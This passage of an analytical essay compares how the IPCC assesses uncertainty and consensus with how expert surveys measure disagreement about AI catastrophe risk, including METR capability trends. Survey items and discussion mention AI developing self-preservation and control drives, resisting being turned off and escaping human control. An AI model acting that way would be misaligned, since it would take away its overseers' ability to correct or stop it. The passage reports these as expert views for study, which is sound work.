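Critics have long argued that seeking agreement draws attention to the middle of a range. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) wrote that the expected outcomes in IPCC reports become fixed in policymakers' minds, while consensus may leave out or play down the extremes. They thought that the credibility of climate science was by then well established, and that governments needed a full account of the uncertainty more than further consensus.

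Their main example was sea level. The IPCC's 2007 projections left out the possibility that ice sheets would flow into the sea much faster, because scientists did not understand the process well enough. The report mentioned the omission, but a planner who read only the projected range could have built flood defences too low. James Hansen blamed what he called "scientific reticence", a reluctance among experts to discuss the more extreme possibilities.

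In response, the 2010 guidance asked authors to report on the tails of a distribution, the improbable values at either end. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment, whose first volume was the 2021 report, went further and gave part of its summary to low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes, which are improbable or hard to assign a probability to but would do great damage. The list included warming well above the very likely range, a collapse of the Atlantic currents, forest dieback and much faster melting in Antarctica. It also included a natural event, a series of large volcanic eruptions within a few decades.

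India objected to this part of the summary as speculative, and Saudi Arabia called the uncertainty unhelpful. Denmark, Germany, Mexico and others replied that such events matter greatly for policy, and the section stayed. When delegates asked for probabilities, the authors said "cannot be ruled out" was the best they could offer for outcomes such as rapid Antarctic melting.

Saying that an outcome cannot be ruled out answers the complaint about omission better than the demand for a full account of uncertainty. The phrase covers both a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-ten-thousand chance, yet a coastal city would prepare for them very differently. The IPCC was right not to invent a number, but planners deciding how high to build still need some idea of the odds, which the phrase doesn't provide.

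### Do authors err towards caution?

The approval process gives authors a reason to be cautious even before governments make any changes. According to interviews that O'Reilly cites, some authors leave a statement out of the summary because they expect a long fight over it. The statement may remain in the full report, which fewer people will read. One author viewed the process more favourably, calling the need to think about confidence levels at this stage a "reality check".

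The IPCC's caution can increase or reduce the uncertainty it reports. Grading its combined range for human-caused warming as only "likely" increased the stated uncertainty, and readers could see that. Leaving fast-moving ice out of a projection instead made high values look less probable than many experts thought they were. The second kind of caution is more harmful, because readers can't allow for a risk that the range leaves out.

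Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that experts in a group tend to converge on one view and then trust it too much, which makes their uncertainty ranges too narrow. They suggest that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion starts. This precaution takes little effort and leaves a record of how far the authors disagreed at first.

### How readers understand the words

Calibrated language works only if readers know what the terms mean. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that people interpret the same likelihood word differently depending on how serious the outcome seems. Framing also matters, since a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving. They advise authors to consider stating a risk both ways, and to give numerical probabilities where they can.

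Even McSweeney, a climate journalist, misstates the 2013 finding, saying that scientists were 95 to 100% sure that humans were warming the planet. The IPCC had attached that probability to a stronger claim, that humans were the dominant cause. McSweeney's version implies up to a 5% chance that people had no warming effect at all. Most of that 5% would have covered cases where people had caused some of the warming but less than half. Printing the percentages would not have prevented this mistake, because McSweeney had the right percentage but attached it to the wrong claim.

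O'Reilly argues that IPCC authors find it hard to grade detailed local studies, interpretive social science and Indigenous knowledge on the IPCC's grading scales, and so tend to leave them out of the key findings. This matters more for questions about how societies respond than for the cause of warming or climate sensitivity, which are physical questions.

### Consensus and dissent

Hulme makes a more basic objection in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, arguing that the IPCC should not aim for consensus so single-mindedly. Pressure to agree can lead experts to agree before they have settled a question. Hulme cites an experiment in which similarly qualified groups reached quite different conclusions from identical data, so one team's agreed answer may partly reflect who was on the team. Courts and parliaments publish split decisions without losing their authority. On this view, the IPCC would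 be more credible if it encouraged minority reports, which its rules allow but authors rarely use, or if it held votes or published the spread of individual experts' estimates.

van der Sluijs (2010) adds a political argument. By giving too little exposure to scientific and political dissent, the consensus approach helped to politicise climate science, and in the Netherlands it got in the way of a full political debate.

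Climate scientists writing at RealClimate answered a cruder form of the complaint, that consensus has nothing to do with science. They largely agreed but thought it beside the point. They said researchers can pursue contrary ideas whatever the consensus is, and that the consensus matters mainly when scientists have to explain their field to policymakers and the media. They also said nobody should use it to hide areas of doubt.

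Hulme's objection is stronger for some findings than for others. Hulme takes from the philosopher Boaz Miller three conditions under which agreement is a sign of knowledge: the experts share standards of evidence, different kinds of evidence point the same way, and the people who agree come from varied backgrounds. The finding that humans are causing global warming does well on the second condition, since surface temperatures, satellite data and ocean heat all support it. A minority report on that question would add little. In 2013 the evidence on climate sensitivity did not converge, and the IPCC showed this by not giving a best estimate. Readers would have learned more from a table of the authors' individual estimates, which would have shown whether most of them leaned towards the low end or the group was evenly split.

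The objection is strongest where evidence is limited. For example, IPCC authors have low confidence in estimates of how much thawing permafrost will add to warming. An agreed statement of low confidence can hide a disagreement between experts who expect a serious problem and those who expect almost none.

### Did public messaging overstate certainty?

Some critics accept the IPCC's findings but dislike how campaigners use them. *Beyond counting climate consensus*, by Pearce, Grundmann and colleagues, argues that repeating minimal claims such as "humans cause global warming" distracts from more urgent questions about values and policy. A person can accept that claim and still oppose a carbon tax, so proving the consensus again is unlikely to end disagreement about the tax.

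An essay in Asterisk argues that climate advocates replaced an honest case for acting under uncertainty with false certainty about catastrophe. It cites a 2018 Guardian headline that 12 years were left to limit "climate change catastrophe". The IPCC's wording was sound, but the newspaper changed its meaning. The IPCC report had estimated how soon emissions would have to fall to keep warming to 1.5°C, a limit that diplomats had chosen. It had not identified a point at which catastrophe begins.

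The essay also objects that many researchers treated a scenario with very high coal use as the expected future. This mistake concerns uncertainty about what people will do, called scenario uncertainty, which the calibrated scales don't cover. IPCC authors estimate how the climate would respond to a scenario without judging whether the scenario is plausible. At the 2021 session, governments agreed to a footnote saying the IPCC is neutral on the assumptions behind its scenarios. The footnote is accurate, but readers can still mistake an extreme scenario for a forecast.

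The essay overstates its case on extreme weather. It claims that the IPCC found no major global shifts in hurricanes or droughts, and that studies attributing single weather events to climate change break with the IPCC's methods. The IPCC did have low confidence in long-term trends in the total number of tropical cyclones. But the summary that governments approved in 2021 says that evidence of human influence on heatwaves, heavy rain, droughts and tropical cyclones had strengthened since 2013. When India asked for the basis for one of the statements on extreme heat, the IPCC authors pointed to studies of individual heatwaves in Japan, North America and Siberia.

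## What surveys show about agreement in the two fields

A few hundred authors write each IPCC report, so other researchers have checked whether climate scientists in general agree with them. Some count how many published papers accept that people are causing the warming, and others send scientists questionnaires. Researchers who survey AI experts often ask them instead for the probability of a future catastrophe, which explains part of the difference between the two fields.

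### Counting papers on the cause of warming

The historian Naomi Oreskes made the best-known early count in 2004. She read 928 abstracts about global climate change from 1993 to 2003 and found none that rejected the view that humans are causing global warming. She classed 75% as endorsing that view, assuming that papers about the effects of climate change or ways to limit it implicitly accept it.

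John Cook and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013). Volunteers from the website Skeptical Science rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. Two people rated each abstract without seeing its authors or journal. They initially disagreed on a third of the abstracts. After comparing notes, they still disagreed on 16%, and another person settled those. About two thirds of the abstracts took no position on the cause of warming. Of the rest, 97.1% endorsed the view that humans are causing it, which is the source of the famous 97% figure.

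Cook and colleagues also asked 8,547 authors to rate their own papers, and 1,200 did so. They rated only about 36% of their papers as taking no position, so many papers that don't mention the cause in the abstract accept it in the text. Among the papers that took a position, 97.2% endorsed human-caused warming, almost the same share as before.

Lynas, Houlton and Perry extended the count to 2020 in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (2021). They randomly selected 3,000 abstracts from 88,125 climate papers and excluded 282 that were not about climate science itself.

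| | Cook and colleagues, 1991–2011 | Lynas and colleagues, 2012–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 11,944 | 2,718 |
| Endorsed human cause | 32.6% | 31.1% |
| Took no position | 66.4% | 68.8% |
| Rejected it or called it uncertain | 1.0% | 0.15% |
| Agreement, leaving out "no position" | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Agreement, counting "no position" as agreement | 99.0% | 99.85% |

Researchers have long disagreed about the last two rows. Lynas and colleagues prefer the bottom one because they think it very unlikely that researchers who doubted the human cause would repeatedly publish studies of the effects of warming without ever mentioning their doubts. They also cite James Powell's argument that specialists in plate tectonics rarely restate that they accept the theory. Several of Cook's co-authors replied that a paper on sea-floor spreading still implicitly supports plate tectonics, so raters can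 count it without treating silence as agreement.

An abstract that takes no position is weak evidence of what its author believes. A biologist who studies fish in a warming lake may have no informed opinion on why the lake is warming, and 790 of the 1,869 abstracts without a position in the newer sample were about methods and measurement. The evidence that few papers dissent is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how anyone classifies abstracts without a position. Lynas and colleagues ranked all 88,125 papers by their use of words that were unusually common in sceptical papers, such as "cosmic" and "rays", then read the top 1,000 abstracts and found 28 sceptical ones.

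These percentages measure agreement with a weaker claim than the IPCC's. Only 19 of the 3,000 abstracts explicitly called humans the main cause. Most of the others that counted as endorsements either mentioned human influence without quantifying it or assumed it.

### Asking scientists about the cause

A survey counts each person once, unlike a count of papers, which gives prolific authors more weight. In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Zimmerman found that 80% of Earth scientists and 97.4% of actively publishing climate scientists agreed that humans were causing global warming, according to Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger*.

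Myers, Doran and colleagues repeated the survey ten years later in *Consensus revisited* (2021). They invited 10,929 geoscientists and got 2,780 replies. Agreement that the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity ranged from 91% to 100%, and generally rose with expertise. They also checked the publication records of people who called themselves climate experts, and confirmed 153 as experts. All but two of the 153 agreed, including everyone who had published at least 20 climate papers in the previous five years.

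Agreement may rise with expertise because people who know the evidence better find it convincing, or because people who doubt the consensus find it harder to publish and so never come to count as experts. The second explanation is less plausible because agreement also rose among meteorologists, from 64% to 91% between the two surveys. They work in a neighbouring field, and their careers depend less on climate journals.

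The most detailed survey is *Scientists' Views about Attribution of Global Warming*, by Verheggen, Strengers and colleagues (2014). In 2012 they invited about 6,550 people who had worked on any aspect of climate change, including its effects and ways to limit it, and 1,868 replied. They asked what share of the warming since the mid-twentieth century came from greenhouse gases and, in a separate, less precise question, how strongly each of several factors had warmed the planet. The results depend on which question is used and which respondents are counted.

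| Question and respondents | Agreed that greenhouse gases were the main cause |
|---|---|
| Share of warming, everyone | 66% |
| Share of warming, only those who gave a definite answer | about 85% |
| Strength of each factor, everyone | 83% |
| Both questions, definite answers from people with more than 10 papers | 90% |

On the question about shares, 22% chose "unknown", "I do not know" or "other", compared with 4% on the looser question. *PBL survey shows strong scientific consensus* (Verheggen, 2015) uses a thought experiment to argue for leaving these answers out. If the survey had asked for the share to the nearest percentage point, nearly everyone would have answered "I don't know". Including those answers would then put the consensus at a few percent, although nobody had changed their mind about the cause. Of the 129 people who explained an indefinite answer, 100 said the question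 was difficult, which supports this reading.

A blog post, Fabius Maximus' *The 97% consensus of climate scientists is only 47%* (2015), gives an even lower figure. It divides the number of respondents who were sufficiently confident that greenhouse gases caused most of the warming by the number who answered the question about shares. Verheggen objected that this used the wrong standard. The IPCC used "extremely likely" for human influence as a whole but only "very likely" for greenhouse gases alone, so the post counted scientists who chose "very likely" as dissenters even though they agreed with the IPCC.

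It is also awkward to ask in a survey what share of the observed warming greenhouse gases alone have caused. Aerosols have offset some of the warming, so a well-informed respondent could reasonably have answered "more than 100%". Verheggen and colleagues found that respondents' estimates depended strongly on what they knew or believed about aerosols.

### The same scientists on climate sensitivity

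The 2012 survey also asked for a best estimate of equilibrium climate sensitivity and a range with a 66% chance of containing the true value. *Climate Science Survey* (Strengers, Verheggen and Vringer, 2015) gives the full questions and includes an instruction to skip this one if respondents did not know the answer or thought it was unknown. Of the 1,747 scientists who had just answered the question about what contributed to warming, only 913, roughly half, gave a best estimate of sensitivity, according to PBL, the Dutch environmental agency that ran the survey.

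Respondents who did give a number were, on average, close to the IPCC's estimate. PBL's *Climate Science Survey. Questions and Responses* reports average best estimates slightly below 3°C, with ranges near 1.5 to 4.5°C for most groups. People who had signed public declarations against mainstream climate science gave much lower figures. However, at least 127 respondents had a best estimate above 3.5°C.

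Skeptical Science describes a smaller poll with the same pattern. About 90% of participants called human activity the primary influence on temperature over the past 250 years, and the other 10% called it a secondary one. When the organisers asked how much the world would warm above its 2000 temperature if carbon dioxide reached 550 parts per million, just over 40% chose 2 to 3°C. Most of the rest split between lower and higher values.

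Researchers learn more about individual views from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability judgements from specialists. Each expert gives a probability distribution, for instance by stating a median for climate sensitivity and the values it has a 5% chance of falling below and a 5% chance of exceeding. Morgan and Keith did this with 16 experts in 1995, and Zickfeld and colleagues with 14 in 2010. Millner, Calel and colleagues (2012), in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists’ uncertainty about climate change?*, questioned 29 more and plotted all three sets of answers together. The experts' distributions differed visibly within each study. The two later studies gave similar results, both substantially higher than those from 1995.

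Millner and colleagues also tested whether the experts' stated probabilities matched their beliefs. An expert whose median was 3°C, for example, would choose between a bet paying $50 if sensitivity is above 3°C and a bet paying $50 if a red ball is drawn from an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls. An expert who really thinks sensitivity has a 50% chance of being above 3°C should not care which bet they get. Five of the 29 experts failed at least one such test. Failures were more common among experts who preferred known odds to unknown ones in a standard puzzle with coloured balls (3 of 9) than among the rest (2 of 20).

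With numbers this small, the evidence is suggestive at best. Millner and colleagues took it to mean that some experts know too little about sensitivity, especially its upper end, to express their views as a single probability. They expected the problem to be worse for less studied quantities. If they are right, it should be at least as bad for the probability of an AI catastrophe, since there is no physical theory or measured record from which to estimate it.

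### What AI experts agree on

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the closest AI counterpart to the surveys on the cause of warming. ("P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) It reports how 111 people with experience in machine learning reacted to specific statements. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

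Field took the statements from objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews. Respondents rated each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the survey, artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
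|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
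| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The 77% agreement in the first row is weak evidence of consensus because the statement commits people to very little. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% can agree that researchers should be concerned about it. Since 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The first statement is also about what researchers should do, rather than how AI will behave. Only 51% agreed with the firmest claim about AI behavior, that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge.

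Field found two clusters of answers. People who expected AI to remain a controllable tool tended to think the risks were overstated and an off switch would work. Those who expected it to become an uncontrollable agent tended to think self-preservation would emerge and researchers should worry. Opinions on when to build AGI divided the same way. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the claim that an off switch would work at 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who thought nobody should ever build AGI.

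Many respondents did not know the basic ideas of AI safety research. One is instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The detailed results show that 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, while 21% knew it at least fairly well, though the study's abstract describes that 21% as the share who had heard of it. Another is scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew this idea well, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

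Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is weak, because familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated and so accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about AI safety, so their worry may lead to their familiarity with the research rather than result from it.

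Field tested the idea directly by having each respondent read one of four short passages. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and one was an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. A few minutes' reading can't replace years of study, so the test doesn't refute the idea, but it doesn't support it either.

The pattern resembles the one in climate science, where agreement rises with expertise, but in Field's survey the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning than the others. The group of safety researchers was also tiny. It made up 9% of the sample, which would be about ten people, but the averages in the table are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

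### Estimates of the chance of catastrophe

The largest survey of AI researchers on catastrophic risk is from 2023, when the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 of them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for the survey's main question, the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median among the 1,321 people who answered was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a mean of 14.4% for a version of the question limited to the next 100 years.

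In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament to test whether discussion would bring estimates closer together. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-term predictions. Even after they had exchanged arguments for months, the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

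The institute followed this with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why, and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. But over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would severely harm humanity, including outcomes short of extinction, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the danger would come and what form it would take.

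Well-known individuals differ even more in their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates of 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 20% from Yoshua Bengio and 10 to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton. Field cites an estimate below 1% from Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer. These numbers are hard to compare because some people mean extinction, others include a permanent loss of human power, and many give no date.

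In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a regular survey of 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. According to the survey's first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), little earlier work had systematically mapped the whole range of expert views. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the round from April and May 2026, which covered AI's abilities and general effects but not the chance of catastrophe. AGI was defined as a commercial system that outperforms nearly all professionals at most non-physical work, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

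Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers in that round. Superforecasters' median year for AGI was 2047. The two groups also gave almost identical probabilities for how important AI will be by 2040, and both thought it most likely to be a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity. Most experts (57.5%) and superforecasters (69.8%) expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive. People can agree on all this and still disagree about catastrophe, because a technology as important as electricity could do great good or great harm.

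In the same round, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, the research group METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), 272 experts rated risks in a Delphi study, answering in several rounds and seeing a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Their median ratings of expected harm clustered around "substantial", but they disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were. They disagreed more about subjects such as misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and the concentration of power than about cybercrime, where experts can draw on past cases.

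Language models' answers vary much less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. These answers are not independent, because the models learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably include the human surveys. We would therefore expect a narrow spread whether or not 10% is a good estimate.

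### Comparing the spreads

A simple way to compare the two fields is to divide the high estimate by the low one.

| Estimate | Low | High | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity, IPCC likely range | 2.5°C | 4°C | 1.6 |
| Climate sensitivity, IPCC very likely range | 2°C | 5°C | 2.5 |
| AI extinction by 2100, medians in the tournament | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, medians in the adversarial collaboration | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
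| AI catastrophe, well-known individuals | below 1% | 99.9% | over 100 |

The table exaggerates the contrast, because its rows measure different things. The IPCC's assessed range is one group's judgement of where the true value lies after weighing all the evidence, while the AI figures show how far people differ from one another. If ten climate scientists all gave a best estimate of 3°C and a range of 2 to 5°C, they would agree completely but still be quite uncertain. Ten AI researchers who all put the chance of catastrophe at 50% would also be in complete agreement, despite being about as uncertain as possible.

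An assessed range can also hide disagreement. *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* (Marvel and Webb, 2025) compares two reasonable readings of the evidence from the last ice age. The 90% range for sensitivity was 1.2 to 3.7°C with the temperatures and forcings that Sherwood and colleagues chose, and 2.6 to 4.7°C with those from another research team. Marvel and Webb, who worked on the assessment by Sherwood and colleagues, write that neither it nor the IPCC's report always made clear how experts had resolved their disagreements. They recommend asking individual experts to state their starting assumptions as explicit probabilities. The fairest climate comparison for the AI surveys is therefore with individual elicitations like those of Millner and colleagues, which show disagreement among experts more clearly than a single IPCC range does.

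The AI surveys also ask for the probability of an extreme outcome, and estimates of small probabilities often differ by large ratios. Suppose one climate scientist expects a sensitivity of 2.8°C with a standard deviation of 0.6°C, and another expects 3.3°C with a standard deviation of 1°C, both with bell-shaped distributions. Their best estimates differ by only half a degree, but the first scientist gives about a 0.01% chance of a sensitivity above 5°C and the second gives about 4.5%, more than 300 times as much. If surveys of climate scientists asked only about that chance, the field would look as divided as AI does.

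Climate sensitivity also leaves out what people will do. A Guardian survey, reported by Common Dreams, is a closer match to the AI questions. It asked leading climate scientists how much the world will have warmed by 2100. Nearly 80% expected at least 2.5°C, and only 6% thought warming would be kept to 1.5°C. Climate scientists could largely agree partly because they can extend emissions trends and the warming so far has been measured.

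Even with these allowances, AI experts disagree more deeply than climate scientists. Participants in the adversarial collaboration used the same definition and date and had weeks to examine each other's reasons, but the two groups' estimates still differed by a factor of more than 100. In the invented example, both climate scientists accept the same mechanism and put most of their probability on the same values. Experts in Field's survey disagreed about whether future AI will have goals of its own, a more basic question than how dangerous those goals would be.

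### Who answers, and who counts as an expert

Most people who receive these surveys don't answer them. About 29% replied to Verheggen and colleagues, 25% to Myers and colleagues, and 10% to Field. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. The same could be true of climate surveys, but researchers can check those against a count of published climate papers, which gives a similar result. Counting AI papers would not provide the same check, because few would contain evidence on whether a catastrophe is coming.

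Self-selection can have a very large effect. Before a public event on existential risk at Harvard, organisers asked the audience a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. The median answer was between 40 and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers. People who choose to attend such an event are unlikely to be typical, though *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists other possible reasons for the gap, including a change in the wording, the use of ranges instead of free answers, and more than two years of progress in AI.

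The organisers of the Dutch survey, by contrast, deliberately invited about 200 people who had signed statements against mainstream climate science, to represent the main criticisms. These people made up almost 5% of respondents, and Strengers and colleagues think they raised the share of dissenting answers by a few percentage points. *FAQ for the article “Scientists’ Views about Attribution of Global Warming”* (Verheggen, 2014) gives this as one reason the result was below 97%. Another is that earlier surveys asked only whether human activity was a "significant contributor" to warming, which is easier to accept than a claim that greenhouse gases were the largest contributor.

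Small differences in wording can also mislead the people who run a survey. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panelists whether most of them will agree that AGI exists, so that it can settle the answer later. Predicting what colleagues will say is slightly different from predicting what will happen. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it revised its first report after a reader found an error in how it had presented a question of this type.

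The hardest problem in comparing the surveys is deciding whose opinion should count. On the cause of warming, the relevant experts study the climate system, and the results change little whether researchers define that group broadly or narrowly. On AI catastrophe, the choice of group can change the estimated risk tenfold. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, but many have never studied how such systems might escape control. Superforecasters' record of accuracy comes from questions that resolve within a few years. Safety researchers know the arguments best, but people who think the danger is small have little reason to enter the field. Climate scientists, by contrast, choose their field for many reasons, and a physicist can start studying clouds without any opinion about the cause of warming.

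## Which claims about AI could form an agreed core

Experts who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and those who put it at 20% would both have to accept an agreed core for AI, and each claim in it would have to rule out something a reasonable person might believe. Recent assessments suggest five candidates, only some of which resemble the finding that people warmed the planet: AI's abilities are rising fast, AI already contributes to particular harms, training can produce behaviour that developers did not intend, no known method guarantees control of highly autonomous systems, and loss of control would require certain conditions.

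### The growing length of tasks AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of progress. Its researchers give AI models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and time skilled people on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the human working time of the tasks it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the method, which fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

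p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of 10-hour tasks and 25% of 120-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than the AI's speed, and the AI may finish a 10-hour task in minutes.

In January, METR (2026) calculated that horizons had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, and every 130.8 days among models released since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models have reached about one work week, and that horizons now double every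 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with less than fourfold at the long-run rate.

Even specialists have underestimated this. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, or one work week.

Time horizons are least certain for the newest models. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks in METR's January set had measured human times, and the researchers estimated the rest. It is also hard to estimate the horizon of a model that completes nearly every task. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon of about 12 hours had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

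The doubling time is more secure than the horizons, for much the same reason that attribution survives an error in a model's sensitivity. If horizons grow as

h = h₀ × 2^(m/D)

where m is the number of months and D the doubling time, then multiplying every horizon by the same number changes h₀ and leaves D alone. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this on METR's data. A systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that grows with task length is more serious. If METR's fastest testers did the hardest tasks, those tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical expert, and true progress has been faster than the chart suggests. METR has not released the data needed to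 check.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor does not always make it harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Advancing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than advancing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

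The most damaging criticism is that a computer can check most of METR's tasks automatically, and developers can train models intensively on work of that sort. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites the original study, in which no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Newer evidence is similar. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the designs useful, although ratings had risen over the past year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

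OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on its staff's use of AI agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs OpenAI's models. That puts the horizon for such research at a few hours, compared with a work week on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a much wider gap at 80% reliability, with a projected benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours against about 12 minutes inside OpenAI. The true gap could be smaller, because Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from a different index of AI ability and some of the jobs that employees hand to an agent may be impossible. Naam also argues that the internal horizon grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October, but four months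 is a short time to measure a trend.

None of these critics denies that measured abilities have risen quickly, and Naam calls the real-world ones impressive. A careful version of the claim would be that since 2019 the best models' horizon on well-specified software tasks has doubled at least about every seven months. This rules out a stall in progress, and it holds however large the gap between benchmarks and real work turns out to be. Its climate counterpart is the temperature record, which shows that something has changed but not why or how much it matters.

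One recent finding does attribute the change to a cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), gives a central estimate that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Anyone can download the temperature record and repeat the attribution of global warming, but outsiders cannot check METR's estimate in this way, so sceptics have little reason to accept it, even if it is right.

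### Harm that AI adds

Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. It is the counterpart of attribution, because both depend on a comparison with a world in which the suspected cause is missing:

marginal harm = harm with AI − harm without AI

Suppose criminals cheat 1,000 people with messages written by AI, and 900 of the victims would have fallen for an older kind of scam anyway. AI has added 100 victims, but a count of AI-related crimes would include all 1,000. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, found that research on the misuse of openly released models was mostly too thin to show how much harm the models add beyond what older methods would have caused. They also wanted researchers to account for defences. For instance, banks' use of AI to catch fraud offsets some of the harm,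 much as aerosols offset some greenhouse warming.

Researchers can randomly give some people AI and withhold it from others, although they cannot rerun history without AI. Climate scientists cannot run a similar experiment on planets. The results of the AI experiments depend heavily on the task and on what is being compared.

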